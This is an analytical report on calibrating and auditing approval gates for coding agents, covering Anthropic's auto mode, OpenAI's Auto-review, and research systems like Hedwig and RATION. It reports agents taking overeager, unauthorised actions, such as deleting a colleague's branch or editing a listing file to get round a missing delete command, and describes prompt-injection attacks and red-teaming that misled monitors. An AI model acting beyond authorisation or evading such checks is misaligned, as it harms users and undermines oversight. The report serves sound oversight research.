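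The researchers invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive, generated 20 decisions for each, and trained on each set three times. Hedwig then carried out two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with written instructions describing each developer, and once with no instructions.

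| Agent and developer | Questions asked | Required questions asked | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code with instructions, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None required | 4 |
| Claude Code with instructions, permissive | 0 | None required | 0 |

Without instructions, Claude Code asked no questions. These counts exclude its built-in permission prompts, which appear regardless of the instructions. The difference between Hedwig and Claude Code could easily be due to chance, because each condition was run only once and there were only four required questions. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative, and they have not yet tested Hedwig with real developers.

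The learned weights also raise doubts. In a separate illustration, the cautious developer denied changes to interfaces and data structures, which Hedwig treats as risky. By the paper's definition of the weights, training made risky kinds of change count less heavily against automatic approval for this developer and more heavily for the permissive one. The cautious developer's denials should have had the opposite effect. The feature for past denials may have compensated, but a developer who inspected the weights would be misled about what Hedwig had learned.

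### Limits based on past runs instead of decisions

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on an agent using records of how it carried out similar tasks, rather than human approvals or denials. The paper mainly addresses prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file divert the agent from its task.

RATION first extracts explicit limits from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to email a report to one address in at most two messages, the system blocks other recipients and a third message. It then adds limits based on past runs:

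1. A language model sorts past user requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling.
2. For each category, RATION lists every tool that the agent used in harmless runs. It blocks any other tool.
3. It records how many tool calls each run made, how many of them changed data or contacted someone, and how many tokens (pieces of text) the agent processed.
4. It sets a limit for each quantity at the 95th percentile, the value that about 95% of the runs did not exceed.
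5. If a new run would exceed a limit, RATION holds the action and tells the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half, so that it does not interrupt again immediately.

RATION set its limits from past runs on the same benchmarks it was tested on, but never from the test requests themselves. The past runs had no attacks and no gate. People contributed only the wording of the requests. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user about violations as a possible extension.

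On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defence. The explicit limits alone reduced this to 9.1%, adding the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the limits on quantities reduced it to 1.4%. The last step also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The choice of percentile hardly affected the attack success rate, which was 1.0% when the limits were set at the highest values observed.

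The limits that Du and colleagues call "calibrated" don't relate a score to the frequency of harm. If new runs resemble the old ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed any given limit. The share of harmful runs that stay below it depends on the attack. A single command that deletes forty branches counts as one call, so it could be well within the limits. RATION avoids copying reviewers' mistakes, but it treats whatever the agent usually does as acceptable. Before using it on a company's own log, someone would have to check that the past runs were harmless.

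### Three ways to use the same log

A team with a log of human decisions can add examples to a classifier's prompt, fit a small model on top of the classifier, or fine-tune the classifier, which means training it further to change its weights.

| | Data needed | How to undo it | Risk of copying reviewers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A few decisions per user | Delete the examples | High for similar requests, but the wrong examples are easy to find |
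| Small model or recalibrator | Dozens to hundreds of decisions, including both approvals and denials | Switch it off | Limited if it preserves the order of the scores |
| Fine-tuning | Often thousands of decisions | Restore the old weights, or retrain to remove particular decisions | Highest, and hard to detect |

Examples in a prompt take effect immediately, even when they are wrong. In Wu and colleagues' hybrid, the language model almost always followed correct recommendations from collaborative filtering, and tended to follow incorrect ones too. At an approval gate, one careless approval of a branch deletion could therefore lead the model to approve several more. The team can find and delete that example, but has to recheck the calibration after any change to the prompt.

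A recalibrator such as Platt scaling needs little data. Hossain and colleagues used 60 cases for NEXUS, although a log with only a few percent denials would need many more cases to include enough denials. Reviewers' mistakes can distort the level of the recalibrated scores but can't change the order in which the classifier ranks actions, for example by putting uploads below deletions. Hedwig's regression can change that order because past approvals are among its inputs. To remove the effect of one bad decision, a developer would have to refit the regression from the stored decisions, because the bad decision changed the weights that every later update built on.

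In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict at each step whether a person working with a web agent would intervene. They recorded 400 sessions with 20 people, containing about 2,700 steps by the agent and 1,500 by people. Prediction accuracy rose by 61% to 63% compared with the same models without this training, and users rated an agent that used the predictions 36.8% more useful. But people intervened in only about one step in eight, so a model that never predicted an intervention would be right about 88% of the time. People intervened to correct mistakes, but also to add preferences they had not mentioned or to get past a captcha, so the label "intervened" does not reliably show that the agent's step was harmful.

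A fine-tuned model can learn any consistent mistake reviewers make and repeat it on new actions. If reviewers habitually approve harmful uploads because they look routine, the model can learn that such uploads are fine, and nobody will be able to trace the error to a single entry in the prompt. Better labels would reduce this problem. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents trained on labels that draw on how the task turned out instead of on reviewers' approvals. But those labels reflect whether intervening would help complete the task, so they can miss an action that completes the task while damaging something outside it.

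With all three methods, later logs will contain fewer human decisions. If the system stores the model's approvals as the user's, the next version will learn from the earlier version's predictions.

### Predictable choices can be unsafe

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that choosing an approval system by how well it predicts human decisions can favor a less safe one. A program that approved everything would have matched 86% of the testers' decisions while letting every dangerous command run. Auto mode's classifier, which blocked most of the commands, agreed with the testers on only 23% of them.

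Wu and colleagues' participants also predictably agreed to share data that tools didn't need. Before deciding on permissions, they had selected the data they thought the assistant would need. They agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they had wrongly selected it, and 38% of the time when they had correctly left it out. A model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would share the same unnecessary data.

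Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, directly compared how well a language model's decisions matched users' decisions with how safe they were. They collected 14,682 decisions on whether popular Android apps should have access to resources such as the camera or contacts. Participants also wrote 307 short statements of their privacy preferences. The model decided the same requests with and without these statements. The researchers defined an expected answer in advance for 12 situations. In six of them, the request was essential to what the user was trying to do, and in the other six it brought no apparent benefit or was unrelated to the app's purpose.

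Without the statements, the model matched the majority's decision on up to 86% of tasks, but its agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. Adding the statements improved agreement overall but lowered it for some users. Where there was an expected answer, the model's decision was often safer than the user's. Strictly following a user's stated preferences could make the model's decisions less safe, because users tended to grant too much access.

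The model was not always wrong when it disagreed with the user. Participants gave feedback on 1,298 of the personalised decisions, and where the model had disagreed with them, they preferred its choice 49% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would count those choices as errors. However, participants had seen the model's reasons before giving feedback, so some may have deferred to it rather than noticed a mistake of their own.

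### When preference is the right target

Predicting what the user wants is reasonable for personal data. Whether a fitness app should see someone's medical history depends largely on how that person feels about it, and sharing the data against their wishes would wrong them even if it caused no other harm. People also differ too much for a single rule to suit everyone. Wu and colleagues' participants were split almost evenly on whether to share account credentials and employment details. Groschupp and colleagues defined no expected answer for 15 of their 27 situations because they considered those a matter of personal preference.

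This argument is stronger for refusals than for approvals. A wrongly predicted refusal may leave a task unfinished until the user steps in, but a wrongly predicted approval releases data that the user can't take back. A past approval may also rest on a false belief, such as that a travel site needs a passport number for a domestic flight. Predicting that the user would repeat this mistake does not respect their preference, which was to share what the booking required.

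A user's preference is the right thing to predict when the data belongs to them and they understand who will receive it and why. It is not enough when other people bear the consequences. For example, a phone's contact list contains other people's details, and a developer may be happy to upload customer records that the company forbids anyone to share.

A gate can separately estimate how likely the user is to approve an action and how likely the action is to do harm, and allow it automatically only if approval is likely and harm is unlikely. The user's preference would then decide most requests for their own passport details, while the risk score would decide most commands on a shared server. This gate would prompt the user more often than one that only predicts approvals, because it would also stop harmful actions that the user would have approved.

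## What deployed approval systems show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their classifiers on records of what agents tried to do. For these tests, they published miss rates, false alarm rates and approval rates, but no reliability diagram or ECE. The figures therefore show how often the classifiers were wrong on particular sets of actions, and they depend heavily on how the developers chose those actions.

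### Auto mode's three test sets

On 25 March 2026, Anthropic published results from testing auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, for example by pushing code to an untrusted server or hiding a password in a web address.

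| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 8 false alarms per 100 harmless actions and adds about 10 misses per 100 harmful ones. If 1% of actions are harmful, it prevents about 77 false alarms for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile if a miss is less than 77 times as bad as a needless block. If 0.1% are harmful, that threshold rises to about 780. These figures assume that both error rates would hold on the same traffic, although Anthropic measured them on different sets.

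Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 real calls were harmless. If it assumed so, the false alarm rate may be slightly too high. For example, if ten of the calls were harmful and the classifier blocked eight of them, only 32 of its 40 blocks would be false alarms. The two harmful calls it allowed would be wrongly counted as correct decisions.

### How far to trust the 17%

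If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The count is uncertain because the fast filter's 6.6% does not equal a whole number of actions out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for leaks like the ones Anthropic generated.

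These intervals don't account for how the 52 actions were selected. Someone had denied or flagged each of them, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Suppose half of all overeager actions are conspicuous. People notice 30% of those and 5% of the others, while the classifier misses 10% of the conspicuous ones and 40% of the others. The true miss rate is then 25%, but the rate among the actions people noticed is 14%.

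A set built from what people notice probably contains too many conspicuous actions. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught most swapped digits but few of the errors that took knowledge of the rules to notice. The set could instead contain too many cases that are difficult for the classifier, if employees mostly flagged unusual ones.

Anthropic also used these actions during development, both to tune the fast filter to catch more of them than the reasoning stage does and to compare different inputs for the classifier. Classifiers usually do somewhat worse on new cases than on those that guided their design, which is another reason to suspect that 17% is too low.

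In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to rather than how dangerous the action was, so a better estimate of danger alone would not have prevented them. For example, the classifier could treat a user's earlier approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

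### What Auto-review's 99.1% measures

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that, in a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to act outside the sandbox that users had approved.

A program that approved everything would score 100% on this test. If 1% of the users' approvals were mistakes, a perfect reviewer would score 99.0%, slightly below Auto-review's score. The approval rate therefore measures friction, or how often Auto-review would stop work that users had allowed. It doesn't measure how often Auto-review would approve harmful requests, because the sample excludes requests that users denied and doesn't label the harmful ones they approved.

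OpenAI measured misses on partly synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions (unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations). It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered that figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those ratings. If the researchers were right, some of the harm labels were wrong. But correcting only the labels that conflict with Auto-review's decisions would make it look too accurate, because the labels on the cases it denied would go unchecked.

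On another test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of sessions. A session counts as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it, which is easier than catching every harmful action. A reviewer that missed 30% of harmful actions at random would still catch 97% of sessions that contained three of them. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases any of these safety tests included, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

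In production, OpenAI tracks approval rates, delays, user overrides and frequently flagged commands. Overrides can point to false alarms, but none of these measures would reveal a harmful request that Auto-review approved. OpenAI looks for such failures through red-teaming, in which people and AI systems try to mislead Auto-review. They have sometimes succeeded.

Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on synthetic overeager actions is not comparable with auto mode's 17% on real ones. But both products faced the same prompt-injection attacks in a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's August announcement, no attempt succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so there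 were almost no successful attacks for its classifier to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### What users approve and what they no longer see

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

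The contrast shows that users are willing to refuse an agent's proposals, but plans differ from commands. Users expect to revise a plan, and they may reject it because it is incomplete or takes an approach they dislike. Rejecting 3% of commands could be reasonable if nearly all commands are safe. Finding out whether users approve carelessly or simply see few harmful commands requires testing them with commands known to be dangerous, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The change from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have become more careful, or the users who refused most often may have left manual mode.

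Many users also write rules that remove commands from review. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow commands that start an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad, because the agent can put nearly any operation in a script. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users would have a broad rule, and in the second, 24%. Also, 62% of users had used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

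Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent in YOLO mode.

If a user has an allow-rule for all Python commands, the log contains no human decisions on those commands, however dangerous the script. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so its classifier has to classify those commands. A team that recalibrated a classifier on decisions from manual mode would therefore lack labels for some of the riskiest actions it will have to classify.

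### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

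These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how often the pipeline flags harmless ones. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. The pipeline might flag auto mode sessions more often if they are longer and contain more actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or how many sessions there were overall.

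Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who switches out of auto mode for his most sensitive work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches to interactive mode when the agent reviews other people's code for him. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for severe harm, regardless of which mode is safer. Auto mode was also not yet the default, so its users had chosen to try it.

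Some of the harm in the manual group may have come from commands that no person approved. Manual-mode sessions can include commands that ran under an allow-rule, and Anthropic does not separate these from commands that a person approved.

Using a model to grade the actions could also make auto mode look safer than it is. Actions that ran in auto mode had already passed a language model's check, except for those that skip the classifier. If the grader resembles that classifier, it is likely to miss some of the same harmful actions. Random grading errors that affected both groups equally would instead usually make the difference between them look smaller. Anthropic does not name the grading model or report how often people agreed with it.

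The result agrees in direction with the experiment with testers, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevented. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* describes manual approval as more than twice as likely to result in unrequested harm. That wording attributes the whole difference to the approval mode and applies a comparison of flagged sessions to all approvals.

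Counts of blocked actions are even harder to interpret. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial. False alarms alone could therefore produce the Gusto figure, and someone would have to review the denied actions to tell whether they did.

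### A test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that were clear in purpose but vague in scope. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 prompts that ask an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised, and these were always near similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

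The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 affected unauthorised items. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 19.8% of the authorised actions. It missed 17 of 22 branch deletions, one of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should stop. A language model applied the rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

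Nearly half of the misses, 51 of 115, were edits to files inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. For instance, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it edited the file where the test environment listed its objects and removed the entry. This partly reflects the benchmark's design, since a real storage service would not normally keep its records in the user's project folder. But some teams manage servers through files in their projects, and for them an edit can have immediate consequences.

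The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it evaluated. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so overall a block gave no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Combining different tasks makes the classifier look somewhat worse than it was. Among job cancellations, it blocked half of the harmful actions and about a third of the harmless ones.

According to Ji and colleagues, the classifier seemed to treat commands affecting many items as risky but allow precise commands aimed at the wrong item. It does not see tool output, so it may be unable to check who owns a job or a branch. The data can't firmly establish this pattern because the tasks differed in how many items they involved.

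### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Harmful actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all harmful actions | 142 | 81.0% |

A classifier's miss rate is an average over the harmful actions in a test, so it depends on the mix of those actions. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of blatantly harmful actions and 75% of those that differ from an authorised action only in their target. At the same threshold, its miss rate would be 16.5% in a test where 90% of the harmful actions are blatant and 68.5% in one where only 10% are. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads and don't regard it as a contradiction.

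The two figures also count misses differently. Anthropic's 17% covers overeager actions that the classifier evaluated, while the 81.0% also includes edits that never reached the classifier. The second kind of figure is more relevant to users, because a harmful action does the same damage whether or not the classifier checked it. But a benchmark of ambiguous requests doesn't measure how often such requests occur in ordinary work.

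Risk scores would vary in the same way. If a classifier gave most of these ambiguous deletions a low score, actions with that score would be harmful more often for a team that often makes vague cleanup requests than for a team that names every branch. A recalibration fitted to one team's log could be wrong for the other.

### Changes since these tests

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, it now receives the repository's status. Before a push or a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These additions should help it judge some consequences more accurately, but they don't indicate whether "old branches" included a colleague's.

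Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, measured the effect of some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report the false alarm rate before and after, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions in general.

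According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the classifier in Claude Code 2.1.288 still did not review edits inside the project folder in October 2026. The study replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI, so its results do not give a new miss rate for the standard product.

The people using manual mode have probably changed as well. Now that auto mode is the default, those who still approve commands by hand are more likely to have chosen to, and may read each command more carefully. A later approval rate below 97% would not necessarily mean that individual users had become more attentive.

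## Designing a record that supports calibration

A team can't fill most gaps in an approval log later. It can't recover an old classifier's scores once the vendor has retired the model, and it can't check whose branches an agent deleted if nobody stored a list of them. The team therefore has to decide what to record before it relies on the classifier.

### What each field makes possible

The gate should write each record in stages. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises storing the full context before notifying the reviewer, which preserves the original situation. The gate then adds the decision and the result, and an expert's finding may follow weeks later.

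The example below records the branch deletion. The classifier runs in shadow mode, so the user decides without seeing its verdict.

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and position | Action 7f3a, session 41, 23rd request | Linking later findings, and comparing early requests with late ones |
| Exact action | Delete remote branches old-api, login-fix and draft-ui | Labelling the action and scoring it again |
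| Context | The user's request, the branch list, "shared server" | Judging whether the user authorised the action |
| Prompt as shown | The command without the branch owners | Telling a careless approval from an uninformed one |
| Raw score | 0.30 | Recalibrating, and trying other thresholds |
| Threshold and verdict | 0.50, allow | Reconstructing what the gate did or would have done |
| Versions | Classifier 12, prompt 5, policy 8, agent 3.1 | Separating scores that may mean different things |
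| Route | No rule matched, user asked | Separating human decisions from automatic ones |
| Verdict shown to reviewer | No | Finding decisions that the classifier did not influence |
| Decision and scope | Approved, this action only | Telling one approval from a standing permission |
| Response time and reason | 2.1 seconds, none given | Identifying approvals that the user probably did not read |
| Probability of audit | 0.0101, selected | Weighting the harm label |
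| What ran | The same command, three branches deleted | Checking that the approved action is the one that ran |
| Later finding | Unauthorised: draft-ui held a colleague's only copy | Measuring calibration |

The user's approval conflicts with the expert's finding here. The other fields show that the user answered in about two seconds and that the prompt did not identify who owned the branches, which may explain the conflict.

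The record should include the raw score, which is the classifier's output before any recalibration. If the system stores only the recalibrated score, an analyst has to undo the old recalibration before fitting a new one, which is impossible if isotonic regression has mapped different scores to the same value. If the classifier is a language model, the team should store the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

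The record of every action should include its probability of audit, even if the random draw did not select that action. Without these records, the analyst doesn't know how many actions the sample represents. The gate should store the probability when it makes the draw, because the probability would be hard to reconstruct if the sampling rule later changed.

Published designs cover many of the other fields. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a record with eight parts, including the proposed action, the verdicts and policy version, the approval prompt, the command that ran and its effects. They designed it for investigating incidents and settling disputes, and it has no dedicated field for a risk score, a threshold or the probability of review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the risk score and the rule that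 matched, but not the probability of review. An example entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also counts how often the agent's plan has changed since the user approved it. If the count is high, the old approval may not cover the current action.

Version numbers also matter for interpreting the log. Before version 2.1.216, Anthropic's Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as user rejections. It now records them as "config", so an analyst comparing rejection rates across that update could mistake the new definition for a change in users' behaviour. Even with detailed logging on, the telemetry shortens any tool argument of more than 512 characters, so the logged copy of a long script may omit a harmful line. After a user grants access for a whole session, later actions under that grant also appear as "config". A record should instead give the grant's identifier, so that an analyst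 can trace those actions to the decision that covered them.

### Who writes the record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents often record their own approvals. An agent that misunderstood a user's consent would record its misunderstanding as an approval. The gate should write the record instead, in storage that the agent can't change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues include in each log entry a hash of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. A hash is a short code computed from text that changes if the text is altered. In their tests, mostly on synthetic workloads, the full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The system can't show that every action was logged, or that entries written after an attacker took over the machine are true.

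A team can check for missing entries by comparing the log with other sources, such as the code server's list of deleted branches. In Claude Code, the permission decision and the tool's result carry the same identifier, so a result without a matching decision suggests that a decision is missing from the log. Claude Code also passes this identifier to hooks, programs that a team can set to run before a tool call. A team could therefore run its own classifier in a hook, store the score under the identifier and leave the decision to the user.

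### Four sources of better evidence

Shadow mode prevents the classifier's verdict from influencing the person. Every action the person sees gets both a score and a decision, whatever the score. People still make their usual mistakes, and actions that an allow-rule lets through still have no human decision. Shadow mode requires one classifier call per action, and in the meantime the classifier neither protects users nor reduces the number of prompts they see. A team can also run a new classifier in shadow mode beside the one in use and compare their scores on the same actions. This comparison can't show how the agent would react to the new classifier's blocks.

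Auditing a random sample of actions removes the selection bias that comes from letting a threshold or a user's suspicion determine which actions get a careful review. If the team wants to measure the miss rate of the whole approval gate, the sample should include actions that never reached the classifier, such as those that fixed rules allowed. Audits take expert time, and they usually find harm only after it has happened.

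Planted test prompts are requests with a known correct answer, and the gate never runs them, even if the user approves. They measure how often people deny harmful requests, which ordinary logs can't show. Planting one prompt in every 500 would produce 100 tests from 50,000 prompts. If users denied 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 9% to 22%. The result applies only to harmful requests like the planted ones, so testing with obviously destructive commands would overstate the detection rate for harmful requests in general. Planted prompts also interrupt work, and users who recognise them may start to treat real warnings as tests. The team should tell users that tests occur, and must leave the tests out of the calibration counts.

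Double review corrects the errors of individual experts. Two experts label the same action without seeing each other's answer, the score, the verdict or the user's decision, and a third resolves disagreements. If each of the two misses 20% of harmful actions, their errors are independent and the third expert is always right, the final labels miss 4% of harmful actions. But experts who all lack the same knowledge will still make the same mistake.

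Wrong flags matter most among low-scoring actions. If 1% of the actions in the bottom band are harmful, one such expert would correctly label 0.8% of the band as harmful and wrongly label another 2%, giving an apparent rate of 2.8%, almost three times the true rate. If the budget allows double review of only some actions, those in the bottom band should come first. The record should keep both original labels, because frequent disagreement shows that the definition of harm is unclear.

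### Whether reviewers should see the score

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* calls it a common mistake to show people an agent's decisions without confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty. AWS argues that this information lets reviewers match their scrutiny to the risk. Independent labels require withholding it from reviewers, because people who see a verdict tend to agree with it, as they did in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

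Qualifications in the AWS guidance narrow the disagreement. AWS considers the agent's own confidence less useful at an approval gate, because the agent would not have proposed an action it thought was wrong. It instead recommends signals from independent systems, such as policy checks and anomaly detection, and warns that people over-trust scores when nobody has explained their limits. A separate risk classifier can provide such a signal. But AWS's guidance on human review warns that hostile text in a request can also mislead a language model that classifies it, so that guidance makes fixed rules the authority and the model's judgement an optional input.

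AWS wants the reviewer to get the current decision right, while an analyst wants evidence about the classifier that the classifier hasn't influenced. A team can serve both aims by using different samples:

| Sample | What the person sees | How the team uses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of requests | Action, context, score and an explanation of the score | To run the gate |
| A random 10% of requests | Action and context, then the score after a first answer | The first answer measures unaided judgement, and the final one decides whether the action runs |
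| Expert audit, after the fact | Action, context and consequences, but no score, verdict or user decision | As a harm label |

The gate must choose the 10% at random before anyone sees the request. If users could choose when to reveal the score, they would probably reveal it for the difficult cases, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. AWS also suggests displaying similar past decisions. The gate should hide these until after the first answer too, because some of them will be mistakes.

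Comparing the groups shows how much the score changes people's decisions. Suppose users deny 50% of top-band actions when they see the score and 15% in their first answer when they don't. The score then raises the denial rate by 35 percentage points, and the expert labels can show whether the extra denials were correct. Users in the 10% group have to answer twice, and they may realize from the missing score that the team is studying their answer. They still see the score before the action runs, so they don't lose the warning.

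### Planning an audit of 100,000 actions

Suppose the gate handles 100,000 actions in the proportions of the three-band example, and the team can afford expert labels for 500. Drawing all 500 from the whole log with equal probability would put about 400 in the bottom band, where only four would be harmful. A better plan, known as Neyman allocation, gives each band a number of reviews proportional to its size times its standard deviation. For a band with N actions and a harm rate p, this product is

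N × √[p(1 − p)].

The standard deviation measures how much the labels in a band vary. It is 0.10 in the bottom band, where nearly every label is "harmless", 0.30 in the middle band and 0.49 in the top band. The products are about 7,960, 4,500 and 2,449, which divide the 500 reviews as follows:

| Score | Actions | Harm rate | Reviews | Weight of each review | Harmful actions expected in the sample |
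|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80,000 | 1% | 267 | 300 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 15,000 | 10% | 151 | 99 | 15.1 |
| 0.80 | 5,000 | 40% | 82 | 61 | 32.8 |

On average, the weighted sample gives the correct total of 4,300 harmful actions, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1,300. A sample drawn with equal probability would need about 925 reviews to be as precise.

The audit would almost certainly show that all three original scores are too high. It would estimate the harm rate to within about 5 percentage points in the middle band and about 11 in the top band. Suppose the gate allows only the bottom band. Learn Then Test with δ = 10% could then certify a false omission rate below 3% if the experts found at most four harmful actions among the 267 reviewed actions in that band, which has about an 87% chance of happening. Certifying a rate below 2% would require at most two harmful actions, which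 has about a 50% chance. Moving all 500 reviews to the bottom band would raise that chance only to about 62%.

The plan is weak at detecting changes in the bottom band. If the team raised an alarm whenever an audit found six or more harmful actions there, it would get a false alarm about 5% of the time, but it would detect a doubling of the band's harm rate from 1% to 2% only 44% of the time. The estimated recall at a threshold of 0.30 would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points around the true 81%. A new attack that produced eight low-scoring actions in the whole log would have less than a 3% chance of appearing in the sample. The 267 reviews are also far too few to support a limit of 0.1%.

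The allocation depends on the harm rates that the audit is meant to measure, so the team has to start from an earlier audit or a guess. If it wrongly believed that only 0.1% of bottom-band actions were harmful, it would assign that band 133 reviews instead of 267. A minimum number of reviews per band protects against underestimates like this. A wrong starting rate would not bias the estimates, because the weights use the actual chances of selection.

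At five minutes per review, labelling all 500 actions twice would take about 83 hours. With the error rates assumed earlier, the experts would disagree on about 34 actions, which a third person would have to examine. The margins above hold only if the actions are independent, so it helps to limit how many come from any one session.

### The recalibration cycle

With these records and labels, a team can recalibrate in the following order.

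1. Freeze a version. The classifier model, its prompt, the policy and the definition of harm stay fixed until the cycle ends. If any of them changes, scores from before and after the change should not go into the same fit.
2. Split the records by time, for example into June's actions for fitting and July's for testing. One cycle therefore needs two audits, each with its own expert labels.
3. Estimate the harm rates with inverse-probability weights.
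4. Recalibrate, using the same weights. An audit like the one above would yield about 50 harmful actions, which favours Platt scaling over isotonic regression if the classifier gives many different scores.
5. Set the threshold from the costs or the risk budget, and write down the claim to be tested before reading July's labels. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires a claim to name its policy and version, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them, together with a rule for deciding. "The classifier is safe" does not meet this standard. "In July, at most 2% of the actions that classifier 12 allowed at threshold 0.30 were unauthorised under policy 8" comes close, but it still has to name the records and the decision rule.
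6. Test the frozen correction and threshold on July's records.
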